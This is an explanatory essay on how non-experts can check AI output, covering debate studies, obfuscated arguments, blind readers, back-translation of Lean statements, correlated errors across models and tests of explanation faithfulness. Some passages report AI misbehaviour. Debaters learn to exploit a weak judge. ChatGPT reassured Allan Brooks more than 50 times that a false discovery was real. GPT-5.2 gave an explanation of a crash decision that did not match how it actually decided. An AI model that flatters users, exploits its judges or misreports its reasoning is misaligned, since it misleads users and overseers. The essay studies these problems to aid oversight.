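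In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. The study had 507 participants in five groups. Its percentages are consistent with 92 people in the main debate group and 80 in the consultancy group.

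| Study and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro, consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% |

Debate did better than consultancy both times, but 57.6% is modest when guessing would get 50%. Carro's debate group also started worse than guessing, so part of its improvement may be a return to the average. In groups this small, the final difference between debate and consultancy could easily be chance. Another of Carro's groups went from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading a debate, which makes a real benefit more likely.

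Even 70% accuracy is too low to rely on when most claims are false. Suppose 5% of claimed breakthroughs are true, as in the earlier example, and judges are equally good at recognizing true and false ones. A favorable verdict would raise the chance that a claim is true from 5% to 11% with Rahman's 70% accuracy, and to about 7% with Carro's 57.6%.

The consultancy results in Rahman's study show how little a lone consultant's answers help people decide whether to believe the consultant. When the consultant was right, the share of judges with the right answer rose from 62% to 84%. When the consultant was wrong, it fell from 61% to 37%. The consultant therefore moved judges about as far toward a wrong answer as toward a right one, even though they could ask questions. A real chatbot is usually right more than half the time, so people may still do well by copying its answers, even if they can't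 recognize the wrong ones.

In Carro's study, people did better when the researchers combined their separate verdicts. With votes weighted by confidence, the share of groups with the right answer rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were more reliable, and were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the judges.

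In the full proposal by Irving and colleagues, debaters choose their own answers and train by competing. Rahman and Carro each assigned sides to general-purpose models, so neither study tested the full proposal. Training could make honest debaters better at exposing lies, but it could also teach debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematics problems, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

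### Judges who have already made up their minds

People tend to accept an argument more readily if they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues worried that this bias could make debate fail, because each debate follows only one line of argument. If that line relies on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge rejects, the honest debater may lose.

Rahman's results partly support this worry. After a debate, judges corrected 62% of the wrong answers they had held with low confidence, but only 33% of those they had held with high confidence. But accuracy rose by about seven points both among judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and among skeptical judges.

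A person using a chatbot also tends to expect it to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied 192 people who each answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question an AI model that they knew was usually right. It answered three of the four questions correctly. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers.

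After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73%, and the others 69%. The study found no clear overall benefit from the arguments, but they did help when the model was wrong. The second result came from an unplanned analysis, so it needs repeating, but it fits the earlier finding that texts with arguments for and against an answer made people less likely to accept wrong ones.

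Looking up answers did not reliably help participants in a second study by Recchia and colleagues. After researching the model's answers online, they became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. Asking for the case against an answer before looking for support is probably better.

### When the judge is another model

A person could let a third AI system judge the debate. Carro and colleagues tried this with several models, all well behind the best current ones:

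| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the honest debater but could still be misled by its opponent. Gemma, a very small model, ended up no better than chance.

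Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a format closer to what a chatbot user might try. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. Neither the proposer nor the critic is assigned an answer to defend, and the judge can see the whole problem.

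Adding the critic helped in three of the five combinations of models they tried. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and didn't become noticeably more likely to reject right ones. The critic made no difference in the other two. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success:

1. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
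2. The judge has to check the critic's points, not just summarize them.

The judge gpt-oss-20B failed the second condition. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers examined, it did its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful combinations, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. Five combinations are also too few to establish a general rule.

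Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. Where the critic helped, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For someone checking a single answer, one good critique may therefore be more useful than a long argument between two chatbots, and the time saved is better spent checking what the critic said.

### Flaws nobody can locate

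In the debate about primes, Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted, but a real debater may know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument for it fails.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. They had found ways to stop several tricks, such as making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, they used a form of cross-examination in which the opponent could question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. But they had no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a fatal error that neither debater can find.

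They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can pick a large number X and argue as follows:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X either.
3. So it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that step 1 or step 2 is false but can't tell which. Anyone who could always pick the false step could keep halving the range, as Bob did, until they reached a factor. The honest debater can only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a long but correct proof, and the judge can't easily tell the two situations apart.

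Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could learn to distrust this argument, since factoring is known to be hard. They found less obvious examples in physics, including a question about an iceberg. To build one, a dishonest debater argues for many smaller claims, each of which would support the answer but has only about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument then almost certainly contains a false claim, but neither debater knows which one it is.

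Debaters could avoid the problem by writing everything out in steps that a person can judge, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument can be short for an AI system and still be too long for it to write out this way. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only arguments in which random checks would probably find a flaw if there were one. As the earlier figures on spot checks showed, that excludes long arguments in which a single wrong step is fatal.

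Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in 2025 called *prover-estimator debate*. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives each a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the two continue with that smaller claim. For RSA-2048, the estimator could give steps 1 and 2 a probability of 50% each. To challenge either figure, the prover would have to know something about where the factors are, so the burden falls on the debater who built the argument.

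They proved that an honest debater can win such a debate without needing much more computing power than the opponent, as long as the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. A chain of a hundred necessary, independent steps is not stable, because small doubts about each step add up, as in the earlier arithmetic. An argument from a hundred measurements is stable if the conclusion would hold even if only sixty of them were right. Many mathematical proofs are chains of this kind, though a proof assistant can check those in full. For other subjects, nobody knows how many true claims have a stable argument.

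### An answer stands until someone breaks it

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule to compare AI models on mathematics that people can't easily grade. An answer counts as correct unless a critic convincingly shows a fault in it. The critic has to give something specific, such as a counterexample or an algebra mistake in a particular line, so the judge has to check only that point, not the whole solution.

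The three kinds of fault are an error in the answer, an unclear or contradictory question, and an answer too obscure to check with reasonable effort. A major step without a justification counts against the answer, so its author can't win by being vague. This rule also makes obfuscation harder, but a correct explanation can lose because it is badly written.

Marro and colleagues had eight models write 352 questions and try to answer each other's. Other models judged the critics' objections, and people decided the cases on which those models disagreed. These people had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science, so they weren't laypeople. But using GPT-3.5, the weakest model, as the final judge produced nearly the same ranking of the eight models. This is encouraging, but a ranking averages over many verdicts, so it can be right even if a fair number of them are wrong.

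The rule assumes that critics are capable of finding the error, that they try to find it, and that they can show it in a small part of the answer. The first assumption partly failed in the test. Marro and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same question in which neither answer had been refuted. GPT-5.4 judged that the answers contradicted each other in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or about 4%, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was probably wrong. For pairs of answers from the strongest models, the figure was at most 0.4%. But this comparison can't reveal errors when both models give the same wrong answer.

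An unrefuted answer is therefore only one that these critics did not refute in the time they had. Marro and colleagues also counted an answer as lost after one confirmed error, which is a much stricter rule than letting a chatbot repair its answer after every objection.

The reader of the gravity pages could have one chat session defend them and another attack them, then ask both for the most specific point on which they disagree. If they disagree about whether equation 4 gives the measured acceleration of 9.8 meters per second squared at the Earth's surface, the reader can put in the numbers. But the reader can't settle a dispute about whether an approximation is legitimate. In that case, the pages would fail under the rule about obscurity until the defender supplied something the reader could check.

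## Using a second system that has not seen the question

Everyone in a debate knows which answers are being debated, and that knowledge affects how they read. People proofreading their own letters often see the word they meant instead of the one they typed. Similarly, a model that knows what a solution is supposed to show can read that conclusion into the text.

One remedy is a *blind reader*, a second system that doesn't see the original question, answer or conversation. It writes down what it finds in the rest of the material, and someone compares the result with the part it didn't see. The blind reader can be another company's model or a new session with the original model.

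| Withheld | What the blind reader does | What a match supports |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Reads a solution and writes down the problem it solves | The solution answers the question asked |
| The intended theorem | Translates a formal statement into English | The formal statement has the intended meaning |
| The draft answer | Answers factual questions about the draft's subject | Those facts in the draft are right |
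| The conversation | Judges the finished idea | The idea looks sound to a system that didn't help to produce it |

None of the four tests whether each step of an argument follows from the one before.

### Reconstructing the question from the solution

A system can misread a question and then correctly solve the misread version. *RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023), short for "reversing chain of thought", proposes a way to catch this. A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes on the way to an answer.

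In one example, ChatGPT had to work out how many plants Mary will have left. She received 18 new potted plants yesterday, already has 2 plants on each of her 40 window ledges, and will give away 1 plant from each ledge tomorrow. ChatGPT calculated that she has 2 × 40 = 80 plants, gives away 1 × 40 = 40 and keeps 80 − 40 = 40. The arithmetic is right, but ChatGPT left out the 18 new plants, which bring the correct answer to 58.

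The method has four steps:

1. *Reconstruct.* The model receives only the solution and writes down the problem it appears to solve. Here it wrote that Mary has 2 plants on each of 40 ledges and gives away 1 from each.
2. *List.* The model breaks the original problem and the reconstruction into separate conditions.
3. *Compare.* For each condition on one list, the model says whether it follows from the other list. The 18 new plants appear only in the original, so the solution ignored them. A condition that appeared only in the reconstruction would be one that the solution had invented. The model also checks whether both versions ask for the same thing.
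4. *Revise.* The model gets a list of the differences and tries the problem again.

Xue and colleagues sorted 100 problems that ChatGPT had answered wrongly by the type of error, and counted how often the method found the cause:

| Error in the solution | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored a condition | 5 | 1 |
| Invented or changed a condition | 16 | 15 |
| Answered a different question | 5 | 3 |
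| Calculation, logic or other error | 0 | 55 |

The method found 26 of the 45 misreadings and none of the other 55 errors. This is expected because a blind reader will still reconstruct the right problem from a solution that says 2 × 40 is 90. On a standard set of school word problems, the method raised ChatGPT's score from 79.0% to 82.0%. Current models rarely fail at such problems, but people now give them much longer questions, with more conditions to overlook.

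Hiding one number instead of the whole question can catch calculation errors. In a check of this kind that Weng and colleagues proposed in 2022, the checker gets the question with the proposed answer filled in and one number blanked out, and has to work out the missing number. Suppose the blank is the number of new plants. If the proposed answer is 58, the checker solves x + 80 − 40 = 58 and gets 18, which matches the question. If the proposed answer is 40, or 57 because of an arithmetic slip, the checker gets 0 or 17, which doesn't match.

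But this checker reads most of the question, so it can misread it the same way the first system did. Suppose both systems think that Mary gives away one plant altogether. The first answers 18 + 80 − 1 = 97. The second solves x + 80 − 1 = 97, gets 18 and accepts the wrong answer. A reader who saw only the solution would reconstruct a question in which Mary gives away a single plant, and comparing it with the original would show the mistake.

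*ProgCo* (2025) also works backwards. A model writes a program that starts from the answer and tests whether the question's conditions hold. The model is given both the question and the solution when it writes the program, so the method has the same weakness.

### Translating a formal statement back into English

A blind reader can also help check statement fidelity, which is whether a Lean statement means what its author intended. One model translates the Lean code into English without seeing the original theorem, and someone compares the translation with the original. This suits a non-expert, who can't read Lean but may well notice that one version has "positive whole numbers" where the other has "whole numbers, including 0".

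The translator must not see the comments in the code. An AI system that writes Lean usually adds comments explaining the intended meaning of each theorem, and a translator could copy these without reading the code.

Mei and Douglas used back-translation as part of the combined checks described earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro received each statement and the definitions it used, without comments, and listed in English what the statement claimed, its variables, their constraints and the meaning of each symbol. GPT-5.5 then compared this list with the source.

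They tested the checks on 160 Lean statements, each containing an error they had introduced deliberately. Back-translation exposed 152 of the errors. GPT-5.5 exposed 155 when it read the Lean code and the source side by side, so hiding the source gave no overall advantage. Back-translation did worst on 12 statements that had lost part of the source's content, catching 7 while the direct comparison caught all 12. This may be because a shortened statement can still make a sensible English sentence with no sign that anything is missing, but 12 cases are too few to be sure of the pattern.

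The blind check, back-translation, also raised somewhat more false alarms than the direct comparison. Mei and Douglas took 40 statements from their library, nearly all of them correct, and made copies that differed only in their variable names. Back-translation flagged 9 of the originals and 12 of the copies, while the direct comparison flagged 8 and 7. Since renaming a variable doesn't change a statement's meaning, part of the difference between 9 and 12 must be noise.

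*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a system that translates research papers into Lean. A tool called Hint Cleaner first removes the comments. Theo then runs two blind comparisons and two direct ones, using different models. Another model reviews every reported difference, and one confirmed error is enough to reject the statement.

Theo formalized the main theorems of seven research papers, and human experts confirmed that the final statements were faithful. It also found that a lemma in one of the published proofs was false as written, and produced a counterexample that a computer could check. That paper's main theorem may still be true. These are good results for the whole system, but Soltani Moakhar and colleagues don't report how well the blind comparisons worked on their own. They state that adding a second model makes the judgment significantly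 more accurate, but give no figures.

### Answering questions without seeing the draft

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model check its draft answer by answering questions about it without seeing the draft. In their example, a user asks for politicians born in New York. The model drafts a list that includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg, then writes a question about each name, such as where Hillary Clinton was born. It answers that Clinton was born in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston. It then removes both from the list.

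The model, Llama 65B, is long out of date. When it listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. It often had the relevant fact but didn't use it while writing the list.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested how much hiding the draft helped. The biography score below is roughly the percentage of stated facts that an automatic fact-checker could confirm.

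| Method | Right names in lists | Biography score |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 55.9 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 29% | 60.8 |
| Each question answered separately, draft hidden | 32% | 63.7 |
| The same, plus an explicit comparison with the draft | not tested | 71.4 |

Asking the questions brought a large part of the improvement, and hiding the draft added about three points on each test. Answering all the questions together, still without the draft, did better on the lists, at 36%. The biggest single gain for biographies came from a separate step in which the model compared each answer with the draft. The best version for lists removed about three quarters of the wrong names, but also more than a third of the right ones.

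The wording of the questions mattered too. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the names were right with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" contains the draft's claim, so the draft is no longer fully hidden from the system answering it. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to answer yes to such questions whether or not the claim was true.

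### Judging an idea without the conversation

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto with no advanced training in mathematics, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. He spent about 300 hours talking to it over the next three weeks. The chatbot convinced him that they had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break internet encryption, and he began to warn government agencies. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it reassured him every time. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported the story in *The New York Times* that August.

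Brooks then described the discovery to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. When Brooks confronted ChatGPT with this, it answered that the discovery was not real after all.

It probably mattered more that Gemini had not seen the conversation than that a different company made it. When Hill and Freedman gave parts of the ChatGPT conversation to Gemini and to Anthropic's Claude and had them continue it, both carried on much as ChatGPT had. Brooks might therefore have learned the same thing from a new ChatGPT session with its memory turned off.

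Gemini's verdict is weaker evidence about the mathematics than it looks. Nearly all claims by amateurs to have broken encryption with a chatbot's help are false, so a model could reject them all without reading a formula and almost always be right. The verdict was still useful to Brooks, who had lost sight of how unlikely such a discovery is. But a reader with a real discovery would probably get the same reply. A reader can learn more by asking the new session to identify the first specific claim that fails, and then checking that claim.

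Withholding the pages' introduction from the second system can help. Suppose the reader has read in the introduction to the gravity pages that the new theory predicts how fast stars circle the center of a galaxy. The reader could give a new session only the calculation and ask what it does. If the answer is that the calculation chooses a constant to make the formula agree with the measured speeds, the theory was fitted to those speeds and did not predict them. A physicist would see this at once, but a reader who already believes the introduction could easily miss it.

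A new session seems to help less with ordinary mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of software, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, that contained 150 known errors. On a score that rewards finding errors and penalizes false alarms, Claude got 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the same conversation and 28.6% in a new session given only the work. The difference could easily be chance. The result doesn't contradict the Brooks case, because these conversations involved nothing like three weeks of mutual encouragement.

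Two new Claude sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude session and one session with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two GPT-5.4 sessions did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The study was small, and Song could not fully verify the records of the Claude reviews.

### Too much information, or too little

*Leakage* happens when the text given to a blind reader contains information the reader isn't supposed to have. In one problem from Xue's study, a mailman delivers 4 pieces of junk mail to every house in 81 blocks of 12 houses each, and the task is to find how many pieces he should deliver in each block. The answer is 48. ChatGPT calculated the total for all the blocks, 3,888, but ended its solution with the words "in each block". A blind reader that relied on those words would have reconstructed the right question and missed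 the error. In this case, the reader followed the calculation and wrote a question about the total.

A solution that begins by restating the question leaks far more, because the blind reader can copy the question from it. The person running the check can first delete the restatement and the concluding sentence. *ReverseMath* (2026), which makes new problems by hiding a number in an old one, has a model reject any problem whose text reveals the hidden number. If Mary's problem said that she had 98 plants before giving any away, and that 80 of them were old, a reader could find the missing 18 without using the answer.

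A translator can recognize a famous result without being told what it is. The faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem allowed x, y and z to be 0, but a translator that recognized the theorem might write "no positive whole numbers" from memory and so hide the mistake. Names can also reveal the result. One theorem in Mei and Douglas's library is called `complex_reflection_dlmf`, from which a model that knows the subject can guess the reflection formula even without the comments. Replacing such names with neutral ones would help, as would asking for a translation of each line before a summary.

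Withholding too much from the second system causes false alarms. A reference work may state at the start of a chapter that z is never a whole number, without repeating this beside each formula. The Lean version has to include the condition, so a judge who sees only the formula will think that somebody added it. Mei and Douglas give their judge a file of such conditions. A new chatbot session may also object to a term that the earlier conversation defined, so the reader should supply definitions and data but leave out praise and conclusions.

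It isn't clear that a reviewer should also be denied the original request. In Song's study, withholding it raised the scores of two Gemini models by 2.2 and 3.0 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.2. Song did not test whether these differences were more than chance.

### Comparing the two versions

Somebody still has to decide whether the two versions agree, which is easy to get wrong. In another of Xue's problems, Rebecca has 99 bananas, 9 eggs and 27 marbles, and wants to split her eggs into groups of 3. In the reconstructed problem, she wants to split all the items into groups of 3. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether the two problems were the same, it answered yes. It found the difference only when it compared the conditions one at a time. With a single yes-or-no comparison, the score across the school problems was 74.2%, lower than with no check.

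Comparing answers can also lead a checker to see a conflict that isn't there. In an example from Dhuliawala and colleagues, a draft mentions that the United States annexed Texas in 1845, and the answer to a checking question about when Texas seceded from Mexico is 1836. Both dates are right, because Texas was an independent republic for the nine years in between, but they write that the system should detect an inconsistency. A non-expert in American history could make the same mistake.

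Ambiguous words can hide a difference between the translated statement and the original theorem. A correct translation of the faulty Fermat statement might say that it holds "for all natural numbers". Some people count 0 as a natural number, but a reader who starts at 1 will think the translation matches the original theorem. So it helps to ask the translator whether each variable can be zero or negative.

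The safest procedure for a non-expert is to make two lists of conditions, tick off the ones that match and ask about the rest. Some differences will be harmless. In the reconstruction of Mary's problem, for example, she lives in an apartment instead of a country home, which doesn't affect the number of plants.

### When both systems make the same mistake

Withholding information stops the second system from copying the first, but the two can still make a *shared error*, a mistake with a common source, such as a false statement in text that both learned from.

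Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. But if the second checker misses 60% of the errors that the first one missed, 6% get past both. The second checker then catches only 40% of the errors that the first one missed, rather than the 90% its overall miss rate would suggest.

In the earlier example, a claimed breakthrough that passed one check had a 33% chance of being true. Passing a second, independent check would raise that chance to 83%, but if the checks shared errors as just described, it would rise to only about 44%.

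Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers miss shares *p* and *q* of the errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then both miss

```
p·q + r·√( p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) )
```

The first term is what two independent checkers would both miss, and the second is what shared error adds. When each checker misses 10%, the formula becomes 1% + 9% × *r*. In the example above, the correlation is about 0.56.

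Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation for 15 open models that judged the same true and false claims. They read each verdict from the model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one method of reading that activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, 4.2% of errors would get past both at a correlation of 0.36, and 3.3% at 0.26. If each checker missed only 5%, 2.0% would get past both at a correlation of 0.36, so using more accurate checkers can help more than using less related ones.

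The measurements showed little benefit from mixing families. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another way of reading the models, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

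### How often models agree on a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. Song cites its result for one leaderboard of mostly multiple-choice tests, where two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question has three wrong options, they would match by chance 33% of the time.

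This 60% covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it differs from the 60% in the example of the two checkers. It doesn't measure how often the second model is wrong when the first one is, which someone using a second checker needs to know. But it shows that agreement on an answer is weaker evidence than it would be if models guessed independently.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If the 15 models had been independent and each right only 75% of the time, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. At least one of the 15 gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a person who doesn't know the law can't tell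 which one to believe. Gorbett and colleagues cite a similar finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models provides about as much information as two independent votes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, and the paper concludes that asking all three is only slightly better than asking one. This probably overstates the problem, because the correlation reflects surprising outcomes as well as shared misconceptions. If three good forecasters each give an unlikely event a 10% chance and it happens, all three are off by the same amount without having made any mistake. The gap between models and people is still large.

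Other work found much less overlap. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 decide whether pieces of work met a list of requirements. On average, the models' errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for programming. If overlap means the number of errors both models made divided by the number that either made, then two equally accurate models would each make about 28% and 34% of the other's errors, well below the 60% in the example.

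The type of task may explain the difference. A multiple-choice question often has one tempting wrong answer, and models trained on similar text tend to choose it. Models can make more kinds of mistakes when they grade work. GPT-5.4, for instance, graded programming too strictly and often treated optional conditions as requirements. A second model from another company is therefore probably more useful for criticizing a long explanation than for confirming a single fact.

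Disagreement between the two systems is informative even when their agreement is weak evidence. Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because the claims can't both be true. For written answers, this exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. In the rest, both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks exactly like a correct answer.

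### Another method or another kind of evidence

A checker that works differently from a language model is less likely to share its mistakes. Mei and Douglas ran their numerical test, which tries numbers in a formula, on a collection of graduate-level theorems that a GPT-5.2 judge had already graded. The test flagged 41 Lean statements that the judge had approved, and experts found a real defect in every one. Most were errors in the original text that the Lean version had copied faithfully. The judge only compared the two texts, so it was unlikely to catch an error that appeared in both.

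Even separately built checkers can accept the same false proof, as two kernels did with the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Language models are more vulnerable to shared errors, because a false statement in a popular textbook can lead many of them to the same wrong answer without anyone intending it.

For questions of fact, the second check needs a source outside the models. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers if the model relies only on its own knowledge, especially in fields such as engineering, where details matter and change often. Looking up a document helps only if its information doesn't come from the same mistaken source. If an encyclopedia gives the wrong height for a lighthouse, two chatbots and several travel websites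 may all repeat it. The builder's drawings or a new measurement could provide the correct height.

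## Testing an explanation by its predictions and by planted errors

A new measurement can test a single fact, such as the height of a lighthouse, or a whole explanation. A correct explanation should correctly predict cases its author did not use, and a non-expert can often check these predictions without following the reasoning. This makes prediction useful in medicine and physics, where there is usually no formal proof to check.

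Suppose the formula in the gravity pages contains a constant that the chatbot chose to fit the speeds of stars in ten galaxies. To test the formula, the reader can ask what speeds it gives for an eleventh galaxy, write down the answer and how large an error would count as a failure, and only then look up the measurements. If the reader looks first, the chatbot can probably find a reason why the theory gives whatever value was measured. The chatbot may also have seen the measurements in training, so data published after its training make a better test.

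### Predicting from the explanation alone

A system that wrote an explanation may make predictions using knowledge that the explanation doesn't contain. To prevent this, researchers can give a blind reader only the explanation and have that reader predict the new results.

OpenAI tried this in 2023 on neurons, the small units that make up a language model. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes the method, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives the details:

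1. GPT-4 read five short excerpts, with numbers from 0 to 10 showing how strongly the neuron responded to each word or part of a word. It then wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4, now given only that explanation, predicted the neuron's responses to new text.
3. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual responses, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for guessing.

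Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more.

A wrong explanation can still score highly. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation that it responds to "stop" is too broad. Suppose a text of 1,000 words contains "stop" 12 times, 8 of them after "don't" or "won't". A model that predicts a full response to all 12 still gets a correlation of 0.81. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the explanations to which OpenAI's method assigned the most confidence and found high error rates, and little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role described in the explanations.

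The test can also give away its answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied a common version in which a language model sees snippets of text with some words marked and decides whether those words fit the explanation. On one public website, snippets that should get a "no" had 3.6 marks on average and the others had 1.9. A rule that ignored the explanation and only counted marks was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models. (The rule knew how many marks the "no" snippets had. A version without this information still did better than the models on a fresh sample, at 90.2% against 84.4%.)

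Chen then used ordinary text without these clues. Predictions from the real explanations had an average correlation of 0.331 with the actual responses, and this fell to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the explanations. The explanations therefore contained information, but the original scores were a poor measure of how much. Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score a rule can get without the explanation.

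### Predicting what a model will do next

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built that comparison into their test. A model decides, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model then reads about a patient who differs in one or two details and predicts the first model's decision, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

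```
(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If the explanation raises the accuracy of the predictions from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.10/0.30, or about 33%.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than an explanation from another model that had made the same decision, even if the other model was stronger. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

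This tests whether the explanation describes how the model decides, not whether the patient has heart disease. The explanation could be accurate even if the model applies a bad medical rule.

The good results may also depend on the simple format, in which each case is a short list of facts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used mistakes and odd behavior in open-ended conversations, and found that explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predicting models. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

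The patient whose chatbot agreed about a thyroid problem can run a small version of this test by describing the same symptoms in a new session but naming a different suspected illness. If the chatbot agrees again, the symptoms probably didn't determine its first answer.

### Answers that have to fit together

A checker who doesn't know the right answer may still know how two answers must be related. Software testers have used such relations since 1998 under the name *metamorphic testing*. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives the example that a number and its negative have the same square. If a program gives different squares for 3,417 and −3,417, the tester can tell it has a bug without knowing the square of either.

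Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to AI systems whose answers people cannot judge. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the soccer World Cup. A team must survive the group stage to win, so the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If it answers 40%, at least one of the two figures is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. An answer of 80% would pass the check, though both figures could still be wrong.

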